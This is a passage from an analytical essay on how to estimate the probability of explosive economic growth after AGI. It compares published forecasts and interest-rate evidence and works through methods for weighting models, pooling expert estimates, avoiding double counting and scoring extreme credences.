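| Davidson, 2021, appendix | Over 30% a year per head for over ten years | None | Starts by 2100 | About 30% | Overall |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024 | World output above 130% of its earlier peak | None | 2100 | About 50% | Joint |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024 | World output above 130% of its earlier peak | AGI | 2100 | 33–66% | Conditional |
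| Cotra, 2020 | World growth of 20–30% a year | None | 2050; 2100 | 50%; 80% | Joint |
| Karger and colleagues, 2026 | American growth of 30% a year, five-year average | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 2045–49 | 10% or less for most respondents | Conditional |
| Christensen and co-authors, 2018 | Average growth above 5% a year per head | None | 2100 | 10% or less | Overall |
| AI Impacts, 2016 and 2022 | Technological progress ten times as fast | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2 years; 30 years after | 20%; 80% | Conditional |

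Karger and colleagues misread Erdil and Besiroglu's 50% probability of explosive growth as conditional on AI that can broadly replace human labour. The estimate already accounts for the chance that such automation happens.

### What interest rates can reveal

Investors also make forecasts, and they lose money if they are wrong. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high if markets expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save, so both expectations should push rates up. Long-term real rates were low, so the economists concluded that markets didn't expect such AI within the next few decades.

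The argument uses a standard equation for the real interest rate:

*r* = ρ + γ × *g*

Here *g* is the expected growth of consumption, ρ measures people's impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, while growth of 30% gives 31%.

Rates that high would be obvious, but they would appear only if investors were nearly certain of explosive growth. The table shows the yield on a thirty-year bond for different probabilities that growth jumps from 2% to 30% after fifteen years, rather than staying at 2% for all thirty.

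| Probability of explosive growth after 15 years | Yield on a thirty-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

The yield rises slowly at first because the bond keeps its usual value if growth stays normal. If growth explodes, the bond's owner becomes so rich that its payment is worth almost nothing to them. A 20% chance of explosive growth therefore lowers the bond's price by about 20%, which, spread over thirty years, adds only 0.7 percentage points to the annual yield. That effect would be hard to detect among ordinary changes in rates. Between early 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the yield on thirty-year American inflation-protected bonds rose by more than two points as the central bank raised rates to fight inflation. Low rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth within thirty years,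 but poor evidence that they put its probability below 20%.

The argument also assumes that savers expect to share in the gains. A worker who expects AI to take her job has a reason to save more, which would push rates down. Markets may also be wrong about events this far away. An investor who is sure that rates will rise might have to wait ten years to be proved right, losing money in the meantime, so few people have an incentive to correct a mistake. Chow and his co-authors can reply that anyone who believes markets are wrong could make a fortune by trading on that belief, but this is a reason to expect rates to be roughly right only if enough investors have thought about AGI.

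The main problem with using interest rates for a conditional forecast is that they reflect a joint probability. Suppose we could infer from bond prices that investors see a 4% chance of AGI arriving and causing explosive growth within thirty years. If they think AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by then, their probability of explosive growth given AGI is 80%. If they think AGI has a 40% chance of arriving, that conditional probability is 10%. We can't infer from bond prices which is right. Halperin's own work shows that whether AGI will arrive and whether it would cause explosive growth are separate questions, since he also co-wrote, with Davidson, the 2026 model in which automated research can make growth infinite within a few years.

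### Why the estimates differ

Some of the lowest forecasts are low because they define AI differently. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and one from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that it will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Both forecasts assume AI much like today's, spreading at a realistic pace, rather than AGI. Someone could therefore accept both and still think explosive growth has a 60% chance if AGI is built.

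The information people see before they answer also affects their forecasts. Karger and his co-authors displayed past growth prominently in their survey and suspect that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to it. Readers of Davidson's study see ten thousand years of acceleration and a long list of models that predict explosive growth. Each presentation makes a different answer seem natural. Nobody has tested how large this effect is, though it would be easy to show each version to a random half of the respondents and compare their answers.

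Selection works in the same direction, because people who already find explosive growth plausible are more likely to spend a year writing about it. Open Philanthropy employed Davidson, supported Erdil and Besiroglu's paper and paid for the 2026 survey that found such different views, so a difference in funders can't explain the gap.

It is less clear whether the experts disagree mainly about AI or about economics. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that they disagree about how capable AI will become but largely agree about what would follow. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in their respondents' forecasts. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2045–49, different expectations about growth within the same scenario accounted for 19% of the variation, while different probabilities for the scenarios accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was uncertainty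 within each person's own forecast. Karger and colleagues concluded that, contrary to Cunningham's claim, most of the disagreement is about economics.

Their result depends on how little difference the respondents thought AI would make. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The median economist expected growth of 2.8% in the moderate scenario and 3.5% in the rapid one. With those growth rates, raising the rapid scenario's probability from 6.7% to 20% and lowering the moderate scenario's by the same amount adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the overall forecast. For someone who expects 30% growth in the rapid scenario, the same change would add about 3.6 points. The study therefore shows that different views on AI timelines account for little of the disagreement about growth among these economists,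 but it can't show why they disagree with Davidson, who wasn't in the sample.

Still, the economists and Davidson must disagree mostly about economics, since both assume very capable AI. The economists expect adoption to take decades and bottlenecks to persist, while Davidson expects AI workers to multiply and help remove the bottlenecks. Some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts reasoned as he does. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the fifth of respondents who expected the fastest growth by 2030 often predicted AI-driven scientific breakthroughs strong enough to outweigh any obstacle. A few thought American GDP might stop being a meaningful measure, or that the United States might no longer exist.

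### How much weight each estimate deserves

The survey deserves substantial weight because many respondents have no stake in the idea of explosive growth, and because four different groups gave similar answers. The superforecasters' answers are especially interesting, since these people have been accurate year after year and know better than most how often dramatic predictions fail. However, they earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that usually resolve within about a year. Predicting little change works well on such questions, but it would have failed badly for anyone in the eighteenth century forecasting the nineteenth. The respondents also had to cover employment, inequality and six policies in the same eight hours, which left little time for growth theory.

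The estimates from Davidson and from Erdil and Besiroglu deserve weight because both studies work through the models and objections in enough detail that other researchers can check each step. But the two estimates aren't independent. Erdil and Besiroglu build on Davidson's study, use many of the same models and thank him for his comments, so a mistake in the shared models could make both estimates too high.

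The other figures deserve much less weight. Christensen and his co-authors asked experts who had no reason to think about AGI. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys know AI well, but they were asked about a different kind of acceleration. Cotra's estimate assumes the effect on growth by definition. We can't tell from interest rates whether investors doubt that AGI will be built or doubt its effect on growth.

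A forecaster should also avoid counting the same argument twice. If she has already lowered her credence to 40% because she expects firms to adopt AI slowly, learning that most economists expect moderate growth for the same reason shouldn't lower it much further. The economists' view should move her more if she thinks they understand slow adoption better than she does, for example because they have studied how electricity spread. Similarly, if she has already raised her credence because growth models predict an explosion, she shouldn't raise it again because Davidson, who relied on those models, arrived at 60%.

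## Combining history, models and objections into one number

A forecaster can combine the history, the models and the objections into one probability by estimating how likely each account of growth is to be right, and how likely explosive growth would be if that account were right. Davidson takes a similar approach in an appendix, which he calls a pragmatic guide rather than a watertight argument.

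### How Davidson reached 60%

Davidson assumes that his "AI robots", which can replace workers in any job, already exist. He then estimates how likely they are to drive explosive growth if no unforeseen obstacle gets in the way:

1. He gives 80% weight to idea-based theories, in which research is the ultimate source of growth. With realistic parameter values, these theories predict explosive growth once AI robots exist.
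2. He raises the 80% to 90% because many theories that don't centre on research predict it too.
3. He lowers the 90% to 80% because all these models might fail in an economy where machines have replaced human labour.

Finally, he allows a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck prevents the explosion, which gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

For his overall probability, he also needs the chance that such AI arrives by 2080. He takes a weighted average of about 50% from Cotra's method (weight 0.7), 45% from a survey of AI researchers (0.15) and 15% from his own study of comparable technologies (0.15). The result is about 45%. He adds a 2% chance of explosive growth without such AI:

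0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.28, or roughly 30%.

Davidson also gives about a 75% probability that semi-endogenous models explain recent growth. He uses that figure only to estimate how likely growth is to slow in futures without AI robots, not to calculate the 60%. The 0.75 in the product above is a separate estimate of the chance that no unforeseen bottleneck appears.

The chance of a bottleneck is the weakest number in the calculation, since Davidson writes that he did very little research on it. His answer would be 40% if that chance were 50%, and 72% if it were 10%. To reach the 75% he would have chosen directly, he would have to lower it to about 6%.

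The 80% weight on idea-based theories is also debatable. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson acknowledges that most papers on long-run growth emphasize a one-off structural change around the industrial revolution. Such a change gives less reason to expect AI to speed up growth. He replies that idea-based theories also leave room for structural changes. A forecaster who still finds the one-off explanation more convincing should start below 80%.

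The cut from 90% to 80% could reflect an 11% chance that the models fail, with no chance of explosive growth if they do, or a 20% chance that they fail, with a 40% chance of explosive growth if they do. A forecaster who lists the accounts separately has to choose between these readings.

### A procedure that others can repeat

The calculation is easier to check if every account has its own weight and its own probability.

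1. Fix the question, including what AGI can do, the growth threshold, how long the growth must last and the deadline.
2. List the rival accounts of how the economy would grow after AGI. They should exclude one another, so that at most one can be right.
3. Give each account a weight equal to the credence that it is the right one. The weights must add up to 1.
4. For each account, estimate the probability of explosive growth on the assumption that the account is right. Any obstacle that the account leaves out belongs in this number.
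5. Multiply each weight by its probability and add the products.

In symbols, with weights *w* and probabilities *p*,

P(growth | AGI) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*p*<sub>n</sub>.

Suppose the question is whether gross world product will grow by 30% or more a year for at least five years in a row, starting within 30 years of the creation of an AGI that can also do physical work. The numbers below are illustrative.

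| Account | Weight | Probability of explosive growth if it is right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback models: output pays for more AI workers, who raise output further | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Weak-link models: a few slow tasks limit the whole economy | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| History alone: past changes in growth are the best guide | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.44 |

The 0.80 leaves a 20% chance that something outside the feedback models, such as strict regulation, keeps growth below the threshold. The 0.15 is above zero because output could jump far enough and fast enough to pass the test, even though slow tasks eventually limit it. The 0.30 should already be conditional on AGI, so the forecaster needs to convert her historical base rate before entering it.

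### Which input matters most

To find the most important input, the forecaster can vary each one across the range she finds plausible while holding the others fixed.

| Input | Range tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on feedback models, traded against weak-link models | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.57 |
| Probability under weak-link models | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.54 |
| Probability under feedback models | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.36 to 0.48 |
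| Probability under history alone | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.48 |

The answer depends most on how weight is split between feedback and weak-link models. Moving 0.1 of weight from one to the other changes the answer by 0.065, because their probabilities differ by 0.65. Raising the history probability by 0.1 raises the answer by only 0.02. This forecaster would therefore learn more from evidence about whether slow tasks would remain after AGI than from better estimates of ancient output.

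Whatever weights the forecaster chooses, the result must fall between the lowest and highest probabilities in the table, which are 0.15 and 0.80. A forecaster who chose moderate probabilities for every account will therefore always get a moderate total, so that total is not a new finding. Someone who thinks explosive growth is nearly impossible will disagree with the 0.80 itself, and changing the weights won't settle that disagreement.

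A lower growth threshold would raise the probabilities, probably the weak-link one most. A tenfold rise in output must happen within about nine years to average 30% growth a year, but can take 24 years and still average 10%. Suppose a 10% threshold raises the probabilities to 0.90 for feedback models, 0.40 for weak-link models and 0.45 for history. The total then rises from 0.44 to 0.61. The choice of weights also matters less, since raising the feedback weight from 0.2 to 0.6 now moves the total from 0.51 to 0.71.

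In his appendix, Davidson thinks that if a bottleneck prevents explosive growth, there is an 80% chance that it takes hold only after growth has passed 5% a year, because large countries have already grown faster than that. Given sufficiently advanced AI, this adds 16 percentage points (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8) to his 60% probability of explosive growth, so his probability of growth above 5% is about 76%.

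The total also depends on how long the growth must last. If the question required only one year of 30% growth, a burst of late automation could be enough, so the weak-link probability might double to 0.30. That would raise the original total from 0.44 to 0.50.

### Pooling estimates that disagree

The weighted sum combines accounts of growth. A forecaster may also want to combine other people's opinions, and the best way to do that is less obvious. If one expert gives explosive growth after AGI a 2% chance and another gives it 80%, the plain average is 41%.

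The main alternative is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 2% is odds of 0.0204 and 80% is odds of 4. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

√(0.0204 × 4) = 0.286.

Converting back gives 0.286 / 1.286 = 22%, about half the plain average.

The two methods differ most when an estimate is close to 0% or 100%. For estimates of 30% and 60%, both give about 45%. But if the sceptic in the first example moved from 2% to 0.2%, the plain average would fall only from 41% to 40%, while the log-odds average would fall from 22% to 8%. This sensitivity is a strength if the sceptic has good reasons for a probability ten times lower, but it gives her far too much influence if she simply picked a very small number.

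The statistician Ville Satopää and his colleagues compared pooling methods in 2014, using forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. Averaging log-odds was more accurate than taking the plain average or the median. On about 850 settled questions from Metaculus, the average squared error was 0.130 for log-odds and 0.138 for the plain average. Giving recent forecasts more weight reduced both errors by about 0.015, which is more than the 0.008 difference between the two formulas.

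Satopää's team got even better results by "extremizing", which pushes the pooled probability away from 50% to correct for forecasters who are individually too cautious. It brought no clear improvement on the Metaculus questions. A common form raises the pooled odds to the power 2.5, which would turn the 22% above into 4%. Nobody has a track record of forecasting growth after AGI, so there is no evidence that forecasters are cautious enough to justify such a large correction.

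Another, more theoretical argument for averaging log-odds is that the result is the same whether we pool the experts' estimates before or after they update on new evidence. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, or commutativity. Suppose cheap, capable robots are 60% likely to appear soon if explosive growth is coming and 20% likely if it isn't. If they do appear, both experts should triple their odds of explosive growth. Averaging log-odds then gives 46% in either order, while plain averaging gives 68% if we pool first and 49% if the experts update first.

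*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) disputes that this property is desirable when people have different prior beliefs, and proposes a weaker condition that plain averaging can meet. In the robot example, the sceptic gave the robots a 21% chance of appearing and the optimist gave them 52%, so their appearance is a reason to trust the optimist more. If we adjust the weights in that proportion, to 29% and 71%, the plain average is 68% in either order.

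*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one trusted expert and 10% from another, and doesn't know which to believe. If exactly one expert has the right probability, and each is equally likely to be right, the rules of probability give the plain average, 5.5%. Averaging the log odds instead gives 3.2%.

So the choice depends on what the numbers represent. The procedure above uses a plain weighted average because rival accounts of growth are mutually exclusive. Averaging log-odds is the better default for combining estimates from several people who have each weighed all the accounts but know different things. If an extreme estimate looks careless, the forecaster should leave it out or, if she has more than two estimates, use the median.

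Published estimates on this question are poorly suited to log-odds averaging, because the result depends heavily on the typical respondent's exact probability, which the 2026 survey didn't collect. Most answers to the survey imply only a ceiling of 10%. If we combine that ceiling with Davidson's 60%, ignoring that they concern different events, the plain average is 35% and the log-odds average is 29%. If the typical respondent would have said 1%, the plain average would be about 30% and the log-odds average 11%.

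### Counting the same evidence twice

History can affect the probability both directly and through models built to explain it. Erdil and Besiroglu favour the semi-endogenous model partly because it fits past growth, which is a good reason to give it more weight. But a forecaster who gives it more weight for that reason can't also count the historical acceleration as separate evidence for an explosion.

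Suppose a forecaster gives feedback models a 25% chance of being right and thinks the historical acceleration is three times as likely under them as under rival models. That evidence should raise her probability for feedback models to 50%. If she then triples the odds again because Roodman's curve also points to an explosion, she reaches 75%, but she has counted the same evidence twice, because Roodman fitted his curve to the same history. If explosive growth is 80% likely under feedback models and 20% likely otherwise, the double counting raises her probability of explosive growth from 50% to 65%.

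Roodman's model and Davidson's growth multiplier aren't independent either, because both rely on the same estimates of past output. Davidson reran them without the pre-1800 data. The median date for explosive growth moved from 2043 to 2213 in Roodman's model and from 2093 to 2302 in Davidson's. Roodman's model fits the shorter series badly, so the new dates mean little, but the result shows that errors in the early data could skew both models at once.

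Listing several similar models can also give them too much weight. If a forecaster lists five feedback models, one weak-link model and history alone, and weights all seven equally, her total is 64% using the probabilities above. If she treats the feedback models as one family and weights the three families equally, it is 42%. The extra feedback models raise the first total without adding evidence. She can avoid this by dividing the weight between families before dividing it within them.

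The same care applies to the estimates by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu, which share many models.

Subtracting for the same objection twice causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. In the worked example, the weak-link account already covers slow tasks, and the 0.80 for feedback models already allows for regulation. A forecaster who gets 0.44 and then takes off a quarter "for bottlenecks" counts those obstacles twice and ends up with 0.33. Taking another quarter off Davidson's 60%, which gives 45%, is the same mistake. A semi-endogenous model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, so that objection justifies a further reduction only if they get harder faster than the model assumes.

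A forecaster can prevent most of these errors by listing, beside each probability, the obstacles it covers. If a new objection isn't already listed, she should lower the probability only for the accounts it affects. For example, an objection that lowers the feedback probability from 0.80 to 0.60 reduces the total from 0.44 to 0.36 and doesn't change the other rows.

### Leaving room for an unknown account

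Every account on the list could be wrong. Davidson gives a 20% chance that AI robots would have no tendency to cause explosive growth, and he says most of that 20% represents the possibility that no existing theory suits the situation. A forecaster who omits this possibility gives it zero weight, even though no economy has ever run on AI workers.

In the worked example, "history alone" covers part of this gap. It suits someone who distrusts the theories but still expects the future to resemble the past. It doesn't cover the possibility that AGI changes the economy in ways that neither theory nor history would help us predict, which needs its own row.

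Suppose the forecaster gives an unknown account a weight of 0.2 and shrinks the other weights in proportion. The known accounts then contribute 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.35. If she gives explosive growth a probability of 0.3 under the unknown account, the total is 0.41. Changing that probability to anything from 0 to 1 would keep the total between 0.35 and 0.55.

Adding a row for an unknown account lowers the overall probability of explosive growth only if the forecaster thinks such growth is less likely under that account than under the known ones taken together. Unforeseen obstacles could slow the economy, but unforeseen mechanisms could also speed it up, as industrialization did.

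## The argument for intermediate credences, and the objections to it

Davidson and Erdil and Besiroglu both conclude that nobody should be nearly certain about explosive growth in either direction. Their reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. Growth has risen greatly before, and economists don't fully understand why.
2. Standard growth models predict explosive growth if AI can replace human workers cheaply.
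3. No known objection is decisive.
4. Several objections are credible, and nobody has tested the models in an economy run by AI.
5. Given all this, a credence near 0 or 1 claims knowledge that nobody has.

The probability of explosive growth given AGI should therefore be intermediate, roughly between 10% and 90%. History, the models and the lack of a decisive objection count against a very low credence, but the models are untested and some objections are credible, which counts against a very high one.

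The growth models' prediction affects the probability most. Davidson gives explosive growth this century about a 2% chance if sufficiently advanced AI doesn't arrive in time, though he thinks 5–10% could be reasonable. If AI robots exist, he gives it about 60%. The historical record is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what the models predict once machines can replace workers. Without that prediction, AGI would be one more new technology, and Erdil and Besiroglu think a typical new technology is very unlikely to cause explosive growth. For example, they don't expect it from fusion reactors, even cheap ones.

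### The ignorance story

Davidson's "ignorance story" is a version of the argument for people who trust neither the growth models nor the recent trend. They don't know why growth rose so much over 10,000 years, so they can't tell whether it will rise again. They also don't know why income per person in the richest countries has grown so steadily for 150 years, so they can't tell how long that will last. Davidson concludes that they should give some weight to each pattern and some to the possibility that growth will follow neither.

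He thinks people who believe growth rose in steps should accept this story too. To rule out explosive growth, they would have to be confident that there will be no more steps. They might say they can't imagine what would cause one, but people in 1600 probably couldn't have imagined the industrial methods that later raised growth.

The ignorance story is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it is compatible with probabilities of both 5% and 50%. It also concerns whether growth will rise for any reason, not what AGI would do to growth. Davidson gives it only some weight and relies more on the theory that growth accelerated because more people produced more ideas.

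Erdil and Besiroglu call credences below 20% in explosive growth "unreasonably low" if AI can do most or all tasks in the economy. They also warn against high confidence that growth will explode, but they don't set an upper limit.

Their verdicts on the nine objections don't establish the 20% floor. Suppose each objection has the highest chance of blocking explosive growth that its verdict allows, which is 33% for the five "unlikely" ones and 10% for the four "very unlikely" ones. If the objections are independent, the chance that none succeeds is 0.67<sup>5</sup> × 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 9%. If each has the lowest chance allowed and they overlap as much as possible, the chance that none succeeds is 90%. The floor depends on how far the objections overlap, and a reader could accept all nine verdicts and still hold a credence of 10%.

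### What a credence of 1% requires

Suppose a sceptic grants that explosive growth has a 50% chance if the feedback models are right. To hold an overall credence of 1%, she can give these models a weight of at most 2%, because 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. She can give them the full 2% only if she gives explosive growth no chance under every other account.

If she had started with a weight of 40% on the feedback models, reducing it to 2% would require evidence about 33 times as likely if the models are wrong as if they are right. Economic data from before AGI, such as the survey of executives, are much weaker evidence than that.

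She could also reach 1% by combining several moderate doubts. She might think explosive growth requires capable robots, enough energy and materials, permissive laws in large countries, and customers who will buy from machines. If she gives each a 30% chance, the product is 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or 0.8%. But she has to estimate each probability after the first as if the earlier conditions hold. If AI quickly produced capable robots, expanding mines and power grids would probably be easier too. If the later probabilities rise to 50%, 60% and 70%, the product is about 6%.

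A credence of 1% can be reasonable if the question is narrow enough. If AGI is defined as covering only cognitive work, and annual growth must reach 30% within two years, there would be little time to develop and build robots for physical work. A forecaster could give that outcome a 1% chance and still give explosive growth a 40% chance within thirty years of building an AGI that can also do physical work.

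### What a credence of 99% requires

A forecaster who gives explosive growth a 99% probability can allow at most a 1% chance that at least one objection succeeds, including objections nobody has thought of. A single objection with a 1% chance would reach that limit, and 1% is the lowest chance consistent with Erdil and Besiroglu's verdicts on any of their nine objections. If nine independent objections were equally likely to succeed, each could have only about a 0.11% chance.

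She also has to be nearly certain that the models are sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is correct. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed. The overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Serious flaws may be more common than that. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals,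 and many flawed papers are never retracted.

A forecaster can divide an argument into its theory, the model built on the theory, and the calculations. Suppose she gives the basic theory of growth an 80% chance of being adequate, the model a 70% chance of leaving out nothing important, and the calculations a 95% chance of being right. The argument then has a 53% chance of being sound (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95). If the argument implies a 99% chance of explosive growth, and she would otherwise give 20%, her credence should be 0.53 × 0.99 + 0.47 × 0.2, or 62%.

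The same correction applies to arguments that explosive growth is impossible. If an equally reliable argument implied a probability of 0.1%, her probability should still be about 9%.

Extremely small calculated probabilities, such as the 1 in 10<sup>69</sup> from Roodman's model, usually don't account for this problem. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, for example, spoke of a probability below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a black-hole disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which reports his remark, objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is much larger than the estimate.

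However, doubt about a model pulls a credence towards whatever the forecaster would believe without the model, which need not be near 50%. If a sceptic would put the chance of explosive growth at only 0.5% if her argument for 0.1% failed, the correction raises her credence only to 0.3%. Model uncertainty is therefore a strong objection to a credence of 99%, but it can't justify an intermediate credence without a separate reason to take explosive growth seriously.

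A second, independent argument would reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a 30% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 9%. Adding more growth models helps much less, because they share the assumption that AI can replace labour.

### What an extreme forecast costs if it is wrong

The logarithmic scoring rule penalizes a forecaster by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability she gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores zero.

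| Stated credence | Penalty if growth explodes | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Under logarithmic scoring, stating 1% instead of 40% lowers the penalty by 0.50 if growth doesn't explode, but raises it by 3.69 if it does. On average, 1% therefore scores better only if the true chance of explosive growth is below 0.50 / (0.50 + 3.69), or about 12%. By the same reasoning, 99% scores better than 60% only if the true chance is above about 88%.

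Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance of explosive growth is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. Her best forecast is the average, 15.5%. Under logarithmic scoring, she would expect even a forecast of 40% to do better than one of 1%, because 40% has the better expected score whenever the probability is above about 12%.

The size of the penalty depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, penalizes extreme errors less. Under that rule, a forecast of 1% has a better expected score than one of 40% whenever the true chance is below 20.5%. Neither rule can be used to work out the true chance, and someone convinced that it is 1% will expect to score best by stating 1%. The calculation is useful for someone tempted to round a small credence down to almost zero.

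### Extraordinary claims and the burden of proof

The world economy has never grown by 30% a year, so a sceptic can reasonably demand strong evidence that it will. Suppose she starts with a credence of 1% and thinks the growth models' predictions are three times as likely if AGI would lead to explosive growth as if it wouldn't. Her credence then rises only to 3%. To reach Erdil and Besiroglu's 20%, she would need evidence with a ratio of about 25 instead of three, and agreement between closely related models isn't that strong. If she starts at 10%, the same predictions raise her credence to 25%.

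The objection therefore succeeds if 1% is the right starting point. That figure may be right for a typical invention, but the starting point here should already assume AGI. No past technology comes close to machines that can do all human work, so a large change in growth is less surprising once we assume that such machines exist.

A forecast of steady growth also implies large changes if the growth lasts long enough. In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond quotes the historian Ian Morris, who calculates that a century of 3.5% growth would make the world economy about thirty times larger. Morris thinks this would require profound changes, because the resources we now use couldn't support it. At 30% a year, the same increase would take 13 years. Hammond takes this as a reason for doubt, since even 3% growth is hard to maintain, and his point about the difficulty is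 fair.

Each side may also try to place the burden of proof on the other. Davidson writes that anyone who wants to rule out explosive growth must reject every theory that makes it plausible. A sceptic can answer that people who predict something unprecedented should have to prove it. Burdens of proof are useful in court, where a jury may have to acquit someone it thinks is 80% likely to be guilty, but they don't help us choose a credence, because 2% is as definite a claim as 50% and needs as much support.

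### Why ignorance doesn't mean equal probabilities

Someone who knows nothing about future growth might spread her belief evenly across the possibilities, a rule philosophers call the principle of indifference. Its weakness is that the resulting probabilities depend on how she divides up the possibilities.

Davidson sorts future growth in income per person into four bands: below 1.5% a year, 1.5–5%, 5–30%, and above 30%, which counts as explosive. If each band is equally likely, the probability of explosive growth is 25%. If we split the top band at 100% growth, two of the five bands are explosive and the probability is 40%. If we use only two categories, explosive and not explosive, it is 50%.

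The problem remains even if we don't use bands and instead spread our belief evenly over growth rates from 1% to 60% a year.

| What we spread belief evenly over | Probability of growth above 30% |
|---|---|
| The growth rate | 51% |
| The logarithm of the growth rate | 17% |
| The doubling time | 2% |

A growth rate and a doubling time describe the same thing, so neither is the neutral choice. Ignorance can therefore yield a credence of 2% as easily as 51%, which is a serious objection to basing an intermediate credence on ignorance alone.

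Davidson gives the bands unequal probabilities of about 40%, 25%, 8% and 30%, from lowest to highest, without assuming that advanced AI arrives. These rounded figures reflect his judgements about growth theory and AI, so a critic has to dispute those judgements rather than the number of bands.

### Surviving objections isn't the same as having support

A claim can be improbable even if no objection refutes it. For example, nobody can refute a prediction that a fair coin will land heads ten times in a row, but its probability is only about 0.1%. The lack of a decisive objection therefore matters only if there is independent support for explosive growth, which comes mainly from the growth models.

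Hammond thinks this support is very weak. He calls the explosion a trivial consequence of assuming that investment can create workers without limit. He also doubts that economists can extend their models so far beyond the data. He quotes the economist David Deming on studies of why some countries are richer than others, which range from attributing none of the difference to human capital (people's skills and education) to attributing all of it.

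This is a good reason to lower a high credence, but it does little to support a very low one. If economists can't tell whether human capital explains none of the income gap or all of it, they can't be sure that billions of skilled AI workers would add little. Supposing that AGI is built also satisfies some of the models' assumptions, but AI workers might still not be cheap or useful in such numbers.

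Hammond does give positive reasons for doubt. In Qatar, he argues, guest workers are so plentiful that an additional one adds very little. That would also be true of AI workers if they all did the same few jobs, but AGI could move to wherever labour was scarce. He also thinks present institutions couldn't cope with explosive growth. He compares it to acceleration in a car, where people can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but could be killed by going from 60 to 600 in the same time.

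This could be true, and a forecaster should count it among the obstacles. But Hammond also says he struggles to imagine 30% growth lasting, and Davidson's point about people in 1600 applies to that reason.

### Middle figures that hide a lack of analysis

A forecaster who answers 50% may have studied the question for a year or not thought about it at all. Her answers to related questions can help show which. Growth above 100% a year is a special case of growth above 30%, which is a special case of growth above 10%. If she gives all three a 50% chance, she must be certain that growth will exceed 100% if it exceeds 10%. More likely, she is using 50% to mean "I don't know".

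A middle figure is also safe for a forecaster's reputation, because no single outcome can embarrass her. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecast of 50% receives a penalty of 0.69 whether or not explosive growth occurs. She should publish the weights and probabilities behind her figure so that others can see what would change her mind. Making the figure more extreme wouldn't fix this.

### Numbers and ranges

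Another objection is that any single number is falsely precise. Some philosophers think a person with poor evidence should hold an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities such as 15% to 70%, without treating any value in it as the best.

A range can show how firm an estimate is, which a single number cannot. Two forecasters may both say 40%, but one would accept anything from 35% to 45% and the other anything from 10% to 80%. The second should usually revise her estimate more when good evidence arrives.

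But ranges can make decisions harder. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga described a pair of bets that we can adapt to this question. The first loses $10 if growth explodes and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if growth explodes and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. The first bet is worth taking only if the probability of explosive growth is below 60%, and the second only if it is above 40%. Someone whose credence is the whole range from 15% to 70% has no clear reason to accept either bet on its own, so she may refuse both and miss the certain $5.

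People often can't postpone a decision until the probabilities are precise. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. It argues that risk managers commonly have to use imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. A forecaster can therefore report a number to use in decisions, along with the range it would take under other reasonable assumptions.

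### How wide the defensible range is

If AGI is defined to include physical work and the deadline is a few decades after it arrives, credences in explosive growth from about 10% to about 80% are defensible. A forecaster who gives the feedback models a 20% chance of being right might put the probability of explosive growth at 50% if they are right and 2% if they are wrong, for a total of about 12%. Another who gives the models an 80% chance of being right might use 90% and 30% instead, for a total of 78%. Each could defend those inputs with existing evidence, but the inputs needed for 1% or 99% would be much harder to defend.

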